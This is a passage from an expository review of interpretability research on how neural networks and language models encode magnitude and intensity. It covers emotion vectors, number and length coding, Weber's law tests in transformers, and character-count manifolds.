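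Even where the hypothesis holds, it doesn't make feature activations a ratio scale, because Olah allows for a bias that moves the zero point. The hypothesis also doesn't specify which features have degrees. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) warns against always treating the size of an activation as the amount of a property, but says the two can be expected to correlate for gradable properties such as weight, loudness and redness. This is plausible, but it has to be tested for each property. Olah was tentative about his definitions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law.

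### Features that need more than one dimension

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that don't fit on a line. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. If latitude and longitude vary independently, for example, they form a reducible feature. To find irreducible features, the team grouped similar sparse autoencoder directions and examined the part of the activations that each group reconstructed.

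The language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represented the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months in the same way. Experiments that altered the activations of Mistral 7B and a third model, Llama 3 8B, indicated that both use such circles to calculate with days and months.

The circles are evidence against the claim that every feature is a line, but they are compatible with the idea that scaling represents intensity. On Olah's account, the angle around the circle would specify the day, and the distance from the centre would specify its intensity. A point farther out at Tuesday's angle would represent a more intense Tuesday, though it is unclear what that would mean.

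Engels and colleagues also found the years of the twentieth century arranged in a circle in GPT-2. Years have an order, but a later year has a different angle instead of a longer vector. A network could arrange severities of pain in the same way. Suppose it puts four severities, from mildest to most severe, at 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees on a circle of radius 1. Their horizontal positions are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, so a probe in that direction ranks all four correctly. Their vertical positions are 0, 0.87, 0.87 and 0, so a feature in that direction responds equally to the mildest and the most severe pain. All four vectors have the same length, so the probe's success would not show that the network represents more severe pain with a longer vector.

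### How normalisation flattens a strong feature

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a running activation vector, called the residual stream, for each piece of text. Each layer adds its output to this vector. Before a layer reads the vector, the network usually normalises it, roughly by dividing it by its length. Each layer therefore reads a feature's size relative to everything else in the vector.

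Suppose the rest of the vector has length 10 and is at right angles to the feature. By Pythagoras's theorem, a feature activation of *f* gives the whole vector length √(100 + *f*²), so after rescaling the feature has size *f* ÷ √(100 + *f*²). The last column of the table shows a second feature, which is part of the rest and has a constant activation of 5.

| Feature activation | Length of whole vector | Feature after rescaling | Second feature after rescaling |
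|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 12.8 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 18.9 | 0.85 | 0.26 |

The first doubling multiplies the rescaled feature by 1.9 and the last by 1.4, and the feature cannot exceed 1 at any activation. The curve resembles the response of a cell in visual cortex to contrast, and the square of the rescaled value is given by the Naka–Rushton equation with *n* = 2 and a half-saturation point of 10. As in visual cortex, the result also depends on what else is present. An activation of 8 is rescaled to 0.62 when the rest has a length of 10, but to 0.37 when the rest has a length of 20.

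The raw activation could therefore be proportional to the severity of a pain while its effect on the next layer levels off. That effect would preserve the order of the severities but not their ratios. Comparing activations across layers is also risky because, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out, the vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer from layer to layer. The same activation then makes up a smaller share of the vector in a later layer.

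Doubling the entire vector changes nothing after normalisation, so its overall length is a poor place to store a degree. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared probes that used the original vectors, the vectors rescaled to length one, or only the lengths. Rescaling made almost no difference to accuracy, while the probes that used only the lengths performed close to chance. The probes identified concepts, so these results don't show where a network stores degrees. But rescaling preserves a vector's direction, so an angle can still represent a degree. In the table, raising the feature from 2 to 16 increases the angle between the whole vector and the rest from 11° to 58°.

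Length may still matter. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) argues that in networks that use LayerNorm, a common type of normalisation, direction mostly determines which parts of a text influence one another, while length affects how strongly the network processes them. It adds that this may not apply to networks that use RMSNorm, another common type.

### Emotion vectors and a dose of Tylenol

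*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of graded activation in a large language model. The team studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "sad" and "desperate". For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, making about 205,000 stories. The team then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activation vectors over each story, starting at the 50th token, or piece of text, because the emotion should be apparent by then. To get an "emotion vector" for each emotion, they averaged the results over all its stories and subtracted the mean across emotions.

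Suppose the average activations for calm, sad and terrified stories are (2, 5), (4, 5) and (9, 5). Subtracting their mean, (5, 5), gives the emotion vectors (−3, 0), (−1, 0) and (4, 0). The second entry becomes zero because it was the same for all three emotions. The vectors describe how each emotion differs from the average emotion, not from having no emotion, so a zero on this scale doesn't mean an absence of fear.

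The vectors also picked up some properties of the text unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team recorded activations for emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions that accounted for half the variation in those activations, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors.

They then wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and the team varied the dose from safe to dangerous. They measured the activations at the colon just before the model's reply. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became increasingly active and the "calm" vector became less active, according to Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026).

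In a second version, the user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. At the digit that differed, the model's early layers showed no clear systematic difference in emotion. In later layers, the higher dose made the "terrified" vector more active, and the difference was pronounced at the colon before the reply. Both prompts used the same cheerful wording, so the activation didn't simply follow the user's stated mood.

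Changing only a number is a strong control for wording because both prompts have the same sentence structure and nearly the same tokens, and neither contains a word such as "afraid" or "overdose". A feature that only detected emotional vocabulary would respond equally to both. A feature that responded to large numbers in general could still pass a single such test, so it helps to use several templates with different quantities, as Sofroniew and colleagues did.

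The design is less good at separating degree from category. A normal dose of a painkiller is a routine event, while eight times as much is a poisoning. Imagine one feature for how dangerous a situation is and another for whether it is an emergency, with these made-up activations:

| Dose | Feature for degree of danger | Feature for emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 mg | 2 | 1 |
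| 8,000 mg | 6 | 8 |
| 16,000 mg | 9 | 8 |

Comparing 1,000 with 8,000 milligrams can't distinguish a feature that tracks the degree of danger from one that switches on when a dose is dangerous, because both would rise. Comparing two safe doses or two dangerous ones is more informative. The steady rise over many doses that Anthropic describes is evidence against a single sharp switch, but it could also come from a series of categories (an ordinary dose, a large one, an overdose, a lethal overdose) or from growing certainty that the situation is an emergency.

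The fall in "calm" is weaker evidence than it might seem. Sofroniew and colleagues found that vectors for emotions of opposite valence (pleasantness) tend to point in opposing directions. If "calm" points partly away from "afraid", moving the activations towards "afraid" also lowers the reading for "calm".

It is also unclear whether the higher "afraid" activation represents the danger of the dose or the alarm in the coming reply. Readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the emotion vectors' activity during the model's reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message, so the activation might depend on how alarmed the reply will be. Danger and alarm rise together in this experiment because a more dangerous dose calls for a more alarmed reply. Prompts that describe a grave danger but ask for a calm reply, like an emergency operator's, could help to separate them.

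The activations do at least affect the model's output. Sofroniew and colleagues changed the model's stated preferences by steering with emotion vectors. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated the text as more emotionally intense when the steering was stronger, for five of the six emotions.

### Is arousal the same as intensity?

Each emotion vector might get longer as its emotion gets more intense, but a network could also have one direction for intensity that all emotions share. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the main directions in which their 171 emotion vectors differ. Positions along the first direction correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and positions along the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. "Outraged" and "enthusiastic" lay towards one end of the arousal direction,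 and "nostalgic" and "fulfilled" towards the other.

Arousal here distinguishes kinds of emotion, and each kind can be weak or strong. Someone can be mildly outraged or overwhelmingly nostalgic. So although the team describes arousal as the intensity of an emotion, an arousal direction might rank outrage above nostalgia without reflecting how strong either one is in a particular story.

The arousal direction is also less reliable than the pleasantness direction. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction in the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. Pleasantness correlated with human ratings at 0.72. Arousal reached 0.67, but only in the later layers and with the full set of emotions. In random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation for arousal fell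 to 0.43, and Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two smaller models, each of which wrote its own set of stories. Whichever model read the stories, the correlation with arousal peaked at about 0.2 for stories by Apertus-8B and above 0.4 for those by Gemma-4-E4B. They suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, although they have not checked this. If so, the material used to extract a vector determines in part whether it can measure degree.

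Hollowell did not replicate the layer-by-layer comparison of Tylenol doses because the project had not saved the necessary measurements. The project did reveal a problem with judging degree from the highest activation in a text. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no emotional content of their own, such as parts of the text's structure. Even when a document contained the vector's own emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. These peaks might be accidental, or the model might gather emotional information at such points. Either way, averaging over a passage is safer than comparing single peaks.

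### Detecting emotion and categorising it

Whether a feature responds more strongly to a more emotional text might depend on what the feature is for. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, distinguishes affect reception, which is detecting that something emotionally significant is happening, from emotion categorisation, which is identifying the emotion. Keeman wrote 96 short scenes that suggest an emotion without naming it. One suggests grief by showing a table laid for two, with a photograph and an urn at one place.

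Probes in six language models scored every one of these emotional scenes above every neutral one. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen emotional text scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, was 1.000. To check that the probes weren't just detecting vivid writing, Keeman tried detailed but unemotional narratives, which scored 0.04, compared with 0.999 for emotional ones. The probes had more difficulty identifying which of eight emotions a scene suggested, performing 1% to 7% worse than on texts that contained emotion words.

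Keeman also copied activations from a text with emotion words into the model while it processed a scene that had none. This helped the model categorise the scene's emotion even when the two texts expressed different emotions. The copied activations seem to have carried a general signal that something emotional was happening, and one might expect such a signal to vary in strength.

The experiment does not show that features respond more strongly to a higher degree of emotion, because a probe can reach a perfect AUROC without distinguishing degrees. If neutral texts score below 0.1, a probe that gives 0.9 to every emotional text has an AUROC of 1, and so does one that gives 0.5 to moderate scenes and 0.9 to extreme ones. Keeman's scenes also aimed at the most intense form of each emotion, such as rage instead of annoyance, so their intensity varied little.

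*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) supplies materials for a proper test. It contains 192 emotional scenes of peak intensity, each with a neutral version that matches its characters, setting and sentence structure. It also has 48 emotional scenes of moderate intensity and 48 vivid but unemotional narratives. A peak scene for rage might show a betrayal that can't be undone, while a moderate one might show irritation that builds up over a working day.

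Keeman expects activations to scale with intensity if they reflect detection, and to stay roughly the same within each emotion if they reflect categorisation. Comparing the peak and moderate scenes would test this, but Keeman did not do so, and the predictions still appear untested.

Neither prediction follows strictly from its premise. A feature that detects emotion could saturate, just as a smoke alarm sounds equally loud for a small fire and a large one. A feature that categorises anger might respond more to rage because rage is a clearer example of it. The materials also include only two levels of intensity, which can't distinguish a gradual increase from a step, and one clinical psychologist set those levels by judgement, without a numerical scale. Some of the moderate scenes are more ambiguous than the peak ones, so a weaker response could reflect uncertainty about which emotion is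 present rather than its lower intensity.

### Birth years and adjectives

Numerical facts are easier to test than intensity because researchers know the correct values. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied properties such as birth year (1902 for Karl Popper). In several language models, they found small sets of directions that correlate strongly with such values, and they used those directions to manipulate the models. They call a representation monotonic if the value consistently rises or falls with movement along a direction.

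This is good evidence that activations can vary in an orderly way with a quantity. It is weaker evidence for intensity as scaling, because a birth year is a position on a line, not an amount. Someone born in 1950 doesn't have more birth year than Popper, who was born in 1902, and doubling a birth year is meaningless. The result also doesn't establish that networks space numbers evenly, since a monotonic code could place larger numbers closer together.

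Scalar adjectives, such as "pretty", "beautiful" and "gorgeous", are closer to perceived intensity. *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous* (Garí Soler and Apidianaki, 2020) ranked them using activation vectors from BERT, an early transformer. One of its methods, described in *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking* (2021), subtracts the vector for a mild adjective, such as "smart", from the vector for an extreme one on the same scale, such as "brilliant", with each placed in turn in the same sentence. The difference is an intensity vector, and adjectives whose vectors align with it more closely rank higher. The BERT rankings were better than those from older word vectors, which are the same in every sentence.

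In one variant of its method, *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) takes the intensity vector from one set of adjectives and uses it to rank another. This should fail if each property has its own direction and degree only changes how far a word extends along it. "Smart" and "brilliant" would then differ along a direction for intelligence, but "warm" and "scalding" would not. To the extent that the vector does rank the other adjectives correctly, the network must represent something that extreme words of different kinds share.

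That common element could be rarity rather than intensity. Extreme adjectives tend to be rarer than mild ones, so *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking* uses a word-frequency baseline that ranks rarer words as more intense. A vector that picked out rare words could get many rankings right without responding to the intensity those words describe. The Tylenol prompts control for this better, because the degree changes while the words stay the same.

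### Ten degree words, five answers

A model's answers also provide evidence about degree, as people's ratings do in psychophysics. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) compared models' estimates of emotional intensity in texts with reference scores. GPT-4, with no special training for the task, achieved a concordance above 60% in 9 of 12 categories. Concordance is a stricter standard than correct ordering because it also falls when a model's estimates are consistently too high or too low.

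Models can also blur distinctions that people make in words. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, that architects should spend more time on innovation, and had it choose a percentage of their time. Tabach described the increase with one of ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", and ran each version 30 times.

The ten words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, and the stronger words gave 60%, 65% or 70%. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the word functioned as advice to be moderate. Stronger words generally produced larger answers (rank correlation 0.845). Tabach ordered the words himself, drawing on a standard grammar of English, and did not check the order against people's judgements. Some of the apparent errors may therefore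 be reasonable disagreements about what the words mean.

In those runs the instruction didn't mention how much time the architects already spent on innovation, so the model had no starting point for a slight increase. When Tabach supplied one, the order of the answers improved for starting points between 0% and 10%, with correlations above 0.91. At higher starting points there was less room to increase, and the words made less difference. From 75%, all ten words gave a median of 80%. From 89%, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs. A degree word can sensibly mean different amounts in different situations, but a user starting from 75% would see no effect from choosing "drastically" over "slightly".

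The model may have a different activation for each of the ten words and still give identical answers, because it may choose from a few round numbers. A patient who feels many degrees of pain might likewise only ever say 5, 7 or 10. Tabach measured only the output. Recording the activations at the degree word, and again just before the model gives its number, would show whether the model never distinguished the words or lost the distinctions before it answered.

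## Do artificial networks space magnitudes as Weber's law would predict?

A network can put magnitudes in the right order and still space them in different ways. If the spacing followed Weber's law, equal ratios would correspond to equal steps, so 10 and 20 would be as far apart as 100 and 200. Researchers have looked for this pattern mainly in numbers and lengths, because they know the true values. They have found that both image networks and language models compress the spacing, placing large values closer together than small values that differ by the same amount. It is less clear what causes the compression or whether it affects what the networks do.

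### Units that prefer a number

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories of object, but not to count. They removed the part that classifies the object, showed the remaining network images containing 1 to 30 items, and recorded activity in its last layer. More items usually cover more area, so they used three sets of images. One had dots of random size and spacing, another kept the total area and density constant, and the third used various shapes spread over a constant area.

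A unit counted as number-selective if its response depended on the number of items but showed no significant effect of the image set. Of 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion. Each had a preferred number, much as some auditory cells have a preferred sound level, and its response fell as the number of items moved away from that value.

The curves for larger numbers were wider on an ordinary scale, but all the curves had nearly the same width on a logarithmic scale, as Weber's law would suggest. For example, if a unit that prefers 6 responds well between 4 and 9, one that prefers 20 should respond well between about 13 and 30. But square-root and cube-root scales fitted the curves about equally well, so the results show compression but don't establish its exact form.

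Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more images than the seven Nasr and colleagues had used for each combination of number and image set. With 20 images, only about 2% of units passed, and with 80 none did. On the original test, 12.8% of units passed in a network with random weights, a higher share than in the trained network. Zhang and Wu concluded that the small sample of images had produced the number-selective units.

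A less drastic explanation for the falling percentage is that more images reveal small effects of dot size and density, any of which disqualifies a unit. More images also make a real effect of number easier to detect, so they should not make one disappear. The original units probably carried information about both number and other features. *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019) fits this explanation. It found that number was the main influence when people and deep networks compared sets of items, but that other visual features affected both. It describes number in the network as a population code.

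The random network is a more serious problem for the idea that object recognition creates these units. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights of a trained network and also found number-selective units. Zhang and Wu argue that finding such units in an untrained network shows the test is flawed. Kim and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion in their full study, published in 2021. According to KAIST, the Korean university where the team works, the study suggests that innate abilities can emerge from the statistical complexity of layered connections without any learning.

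A unit can acquire a preferred number by combining inputs from units whose activity rises with number and units whose activity falls. Suppose one unit's activity equals the number of dots up to 10 and then stays at 10, while another's stays at 10 up to ten dots and then falls by one for each extra dot. Their sum is 15 for 5 dots, 20 for 10 dots and 15 for 15 dots. A third unit that subtracts 12 from this sum, and replaces negative results with zero, gives 3, 8 and 3, so it responds most to 10 dots. Random connections will sometimes combine rising and falling units in this way. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes an earlier network by Stoianov and Zorzi with a simpler code, in which some units changed steadily with the number of objects and had no preferred value.

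A unit's preference for a number also doesn't mean that the network represents number abstractly. When Zhang and Wu trained a network specifically to name the number of objects, it was right 95.6% of the time on images like its training images. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% when the objects varied 50% more in size, although it remained accurate for up to four objects.

### Lines of different lengths

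Training does seem to matter for length. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested Weber's law in VGG-16, another network trained to recognise objects. They restated the law in terms of distances between activation vectors. If the law holds, the vectors for lines 10 and 11 units long should be as far apart as those for lines 100 and 110 units long.

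The distances correlated better with absolute differences in length in the network's early layers, and with relative differences in the later ones. A copy of the network with random weights showed no such change, so learning to recognise objects was enough to produce it. The same group had earlier found that relative differences in both length and intensity also matter more than absolute ones when people search a display for an odd item. The network test covered only length, so it doesn't show that the network codes brightness in the same way.

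### Three accounts of numbers in language models

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli summarises conflicting findings about how language models represent numbers. In 2025, AlQuabeh and colleagues examined the main directions in which the activation vectors for numbers vary, and found logarithmic spacing. Zhu and colleagues used linear probes and concluded that models encode numbers linearly. Levy and Geva found that models represent each digit separately, as a position on a circle.

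Cacioli argues that the first two findings describe the same representation, because a probe can recover numbers even when they are spaced logarithmically. If a network placed numbers along a line according to their logarithms, a linear probe could explain about 99% of the variance for numbers spread evenly from 100 to 200, because the logarithm curve is almost straight over that range. From 1 to 1,000, it could explain only about three quarters. But real activation vectors have thousands of entries, and a probe that combines them can do much better, so its success doesn't show how the network spaces the numbers.

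The digit circles are harder to reconcile with either account. If the ten digits are evenly spaced around circles of radius 1, then 200 is 0.62 from 300, because only the hundreds digit changes, and it moves one step. But 200 is 2.0 from 205, because the last digit moves to the opposite side of its circle. Distances in such a code follow neither the difference between the numbers nor their ratio.

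### Cacioli's test of the spacing

Cacioli registered his hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis later because of its result. He measured the distances between activation vectors, asked the models to compare quantities, checked whether neighbouring values lie closer together as they get larger, and altered the activations to see whether the answers changed.

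His two main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and he later added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. All three are small models trained to follow instructions. He gave them short sentences containing one of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, one of 19 durations from a second to a year, or one of 14 physical distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. He averaged the vectors for each value over five sentences and calculated the distance between every pair of averages.

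Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing at all 16 layers chosen for the main analysis, which were in the second half of each main model. This was true for numbers, durations and physical distances, and with both measures of the distance between vectors. At the best layers for numbers in Llama, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variation, compared with 14% to 32% for linear spacing. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better in Qwen, though less closely than in Llama. It was equally clear in the version of Llama without instruction training, so the pattern probably arises when the model learns to predict text.

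The result is strong evidence against even spacing but weaker evidence against the digit circles. To check for effects of digits, Cacioli compared how much of the variation was explained by magnitude and by the number of digits. Magnitude explained 55% to 63%, and the number of digits only 8% to 15%. That control can show whether the step from 99 to 100 is special, but it does not measure positions on circles. His numbers above 9 were also nearly all round, so their last digits rarely changed. A better test would include numbers such as 200, 205 and 299.

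The names of units may also explain part of the spacing of durations and physical distances. Cacioli used mixed units, such as seconds, minutes and hours, and found that the same quantity expressed in two units was less similar than different quantities in one unit. A model that only put the words "second", "minute", "hour" and "year" in order would place many of the durations in roughly logarithmic positions.

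His third method, the test of neighbouring values, did not support the prediction overall. The expected trend appeared for numbers in Llama and for durations in both main models, but not for physical distances or for numbers in Mistral. Because his test values were unevenly spaced, he also adjusted for the size of each logarithmic step, and the trend disappeared, as logarithmic spacing would predict. But he had not planned to use this adjustment to judge the hypothesis, and he reports the original test as a failure.

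### Why a distance is not a threshold

Weber's law describes which differences people notice, and distances between activation vectors cannot show which differences a network can distinguish. The smallest difference a person can notice depends on how far the change in the stimulus shifts the neural response and on how noisy that response is. A language model given the same text again computes the same vector, apart from tiny rounding effects. Without noise, any two different vectors can in principle be told apart, however close they are.

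The surrounding text can act like noise. The vector for 47 varies with the sentence it appears in, and later layers have to pick out the number despite this variation. Suppose numbers lie along a direction at their natural logarithms, so 10 and 11 are 0.095 apart, as are 100 and 110. If the surrounding text typically shifts each position by 0.1, the two pairs are equally hard to separate, as Weber's law requires. If the typical shift is 0.2 near 100 but still 0.1 near 10, numbers near 100 must differ by about 20% to be as easy to separate as numbers near 10 that differ by about 10%.

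Jacob and colleagues' distances have the same limitation, since a given picture of a line also produces the same response every time. Cacioli's averages leave out the variation between sentences, although he reports that the spacing was highly consistent across them. His comparison task matters because a threshold requires a measure of how well the model can use the difference.

### Comparing quantities

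The main task was to choose which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", stood for the larger quantity. Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 5% greater to 89% when it was three times as great. Cacioli estimated a Weber fraction of 0.20 for Llama, within the 0.10 to 0.25 range he gives for people. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36, so the match with people is uncertain. Qwen's estimate was 0.18, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.53. Mistral's was 0.53, and absolute differences predicted its answers better than ratios did.

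Even Llama's errors don't look like those of a person comparing noisy magnitudes. If noise is constant on a logarithmic scale and the threshold is 75% correct, a Weber fraction of 0.20 implies about 57% accuracy for a 5% difference and nearly 100% for a ratio of three. Llama's accuracy changed much less than that. The comparison is only rough, because the estimated Weber fraction includes a correction for favouring one answer position and the raw scores do not. But Cacioli always took the model's most probable answer, so repeating a question would have given the same result. Many of the errors may come from difficult expressions rather than from quantities that are too close together.

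Mistral's results are also hard to interpret. It scored 50% when comparing ordinary numerals such as 47 and 83, apparently because it tended to pick the answer in one position. Cacioli concludes that it represents the magnitudes but can't use them to compare. But he also reports that both main models, including Mistral, scored above 97% on numeral comparisons in the part of the study where he altered activations, so Mistral's low score may reflect the way he asked the question.

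Both main models performed at chance on durations and physical distances, scoring between 47% and 50%, despite the logarithmic spacing. They may have been unable to compare magnitudes, or they may have failed to convert between units. Cacioli had registered a plan to repeat the test with a single unit if the vectors depended on units. They did, but he didn't run that version because he thought the models would fail regardless of the format. Without it, the result shows only that clear spacing does not guarantee success on a harder task.

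### Does the model use the spacing?

Cacioli tested whether the models used these representations by training a probe to predict the logarithm of a number, then shifting the activations along the probe's direction. In Llama's layer 5, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of shifting the activations in random directions. In layer 23, where the spacing was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. He concludes that the early layers help to compare magnitudes, but that the clearest spacing has little to do with the comparison.

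The size of the late effect is uncertain. Cacioli's table gives 0.1 percentage points for layer 23, about 4% of the early effect, but his text gives 1.1, about 40%. In Mistral, the late effect was small but still 2.3 times that of random directions, not much below the ratio of 2.9 in the early layer, so the contrast between layers is clearer in Llama. This contrast also comes from an exploratory analysis, because the registered version used comparisons that were too easy for the shifts to make a difference.

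Another weakness is that the probe had 4,096 weights to fit 26 values. A probe that large can usually fit any 26 values perfectly, including random ones, and many different directions would have worked equally well on the training data. Cacioli checked that the main direction of variation in the activations also followed the logarithm of the number, which makes his chosen direction more credible but does not make it unique. A late layer might also use magnitude through several directions at once, in which case shifting the activations along one of them could have little effect.

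### Does the frequency of numbers explain the spacing?

Efficient coding may explain the compression, because small numbers are more common than large ones. Cacioli counted about 6 million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in a collection of web pages. Their frequency fell roughly as *n*^(−α), with α = 0.77. He regards that value as close enough to 1 to explain logarithmic spacing.

With constant noise, efficient coding predicts a power function with an exponent of 1 − α, or about 0.23. The power function fitted to the distances between vectors had an exponent of about 0.01 in every model. The table shows how much of the range from 1 to 1,000 each tenfold step would receive.

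| Step | Logarithm | Exponent of 0.01 | Exponent of 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| 10 to 100 | 33% | 33% | 30% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 33% | 34% | 52% |

An exponent of 0.01, which would require an α of 0.99, is almost the same as a logarithm. With an exponent of 0.23, the last step is nearly three times as large as the first, so the frequencies predict the right kind of compression but far too little of it.

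Cacioli says that any α between 0.5 and 1.5 gives approximately logarithmic spacing. That range is too wide under the simple formula. An α of 0.5 gives square-root spacing, which makes the step from 100 to 1,000 ten times as large as the step from 1 to 10.

The mismatch could have several explanations. The web pages were not the models' training data, in which numbers might have a different distribution. The constant-noise assumption may not suit a network. Cacioli suggests that the models compress numbers strongly because they have to fit numbers in alongside everything else they represent, though he did not test this. The fitted exponent was also the same in every model, which is suspicious because 0.01 could be the lowest value that the fitting program allowed, although he does not mention such a limit.

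Cacioli compares the models' exponent of 0.01 with the exponents of 0.33 to 3.5 that Stevens found in people, and concludes that the models compress magnitudes more than any human sense does. But Stevens's exponents come from ratings, while Cacioli's come from distances between internal states, so the two may not measure the same thing. A better way to test efficient coding would be to train models on texts with different number frequencies and see whether the spacing changes. Cacioli acknowledges that without such an experiment his evidence is only correlational.

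### Counting characters along a curve

Researchers have traced in much more detail how a language model represents and uses one kind of magnitude, the number of characters on a line of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. To predict a line break, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line and determine whether the next word will fit. It doesn't receive the characters directly, because its input is a sequence of tokens of different lengths.

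The team examined the model with a relative of the sparse autoencoder and found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate positions between their preferred values. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a probe's success does not show that the count lies along a single direction.

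The team also averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. Removing those six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but otherwise affected it little. Replacing the activity for one count with the activity for another could change whether the model started a new line. This is stronger evidence than Cacioli's that the model uses what the researchers found, because the intervention covers the whole curve and has the effect that changing the count should have.

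Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. The features also resemble auditory cells with preferred sound levels, and their ranges widen as the count increases, as the tuning curves for larger numbers do. To follow Weber's law strictly, the width would have to grow in proportion to the count, so widening alone doesn't establish that they do. Small counts are more common, since every line that reaches 100 characters has first passed through 20, so efficient coding might explain the widening.

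The ten features also differ from a population of nerve cells. They are directions in activation space, not separate physical units, and an autoencoder of a different size may divide the same curve somewhat differently. Having many nerve cells helps partly because their noise averages out, whereas the model has to separate 150 counts while its layers repeatedly normalise the vector.

Suppose each extra character moved the vector one unit along a single direction, and the rest of the vector had length 10 and lay at right angles to that direction. After normalisation, only the vector's angle matters. Going from one character to two would turn the vector by 5.6 degrees, but going from 100 to 101 would turn it by 0.06 degrees. If the angle had a constant amount of variation, the smallest distinguishable difference would grow roughly as the square of the count, much faster than the proportional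 growth Weber's law predicts. A curve keeps changing direction, so neighbouring counts stay distinguishable without an ever longer vector.

The curve also makes comparison easier. An attention head, a part of the model that moves information between positions in the text, compares two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. If the count and the line width each lay along one direction, the head would in effect multiply the two numbers. A count of 45 would give 2,250 for a width of 50 and 4,500 for a width of 100, although only the first line is nearly full. With curves, the head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The result is then greatest when the line is almost full, whatever its width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they indicate how many characters remain on the line.

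### When a larger value is not a longer vector

This way of counting conflicts with the idea that intensity is scaling, in which a higher degree only makes the same vector longer. Doubling the vector for 40 characters does not give the vector for 80. The digit circles and the image units with preferred numbers conflict with that idea in the same way.

Engels and colleagues proposed a broader hypothesis that allows such codes. They still treat an activation vector as a sum of features, but a feature can have several dimensions and contribute a position within them instead of a single amount. The character count would then be one feature whose position moves along a curve.

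Distances between vectors can be misleading in such a code. Gurnee and colleagues found that vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those for counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those for still more distant counts are similar again. Distance therefore does not rise steadily with the difference in count, and a test that only compared how well linear and logarithmic spacing fit would miss this pattern.

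Researchers could find out which kind of code a network uses for the severity of pain by averaging its activation vectors at each of many levels of severity, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts. They would then check whether the averages grow along one direction or keep changing direction as severity increases.

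## Does a stronger response mean a higher degree or greater certainty?

Suppose a language model has a feature for anger, and a sentence activates it weakly. The sentence might describe mild anger, as in "She said she was slightly annoyed that he was late." Or it might not make clear whether anyone is angry, as in "She screamed when he walked in," since people also scream from joy or fright. Weak activation could therefore reflect either a low degree of anger or a low probability of it.

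A stronger response could also reflect a combination of degree and certainty. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the annoyed woman is angry and rates her anger at 2 out of 10. The reader thinks there is only a 20% chance that the screaming woman is angry, but would rate her anger at 9 if she were. Multiplying probability by degree gives 1.8 for both, so a network that estimated how much anger to expect would respond equally to the two sentences.

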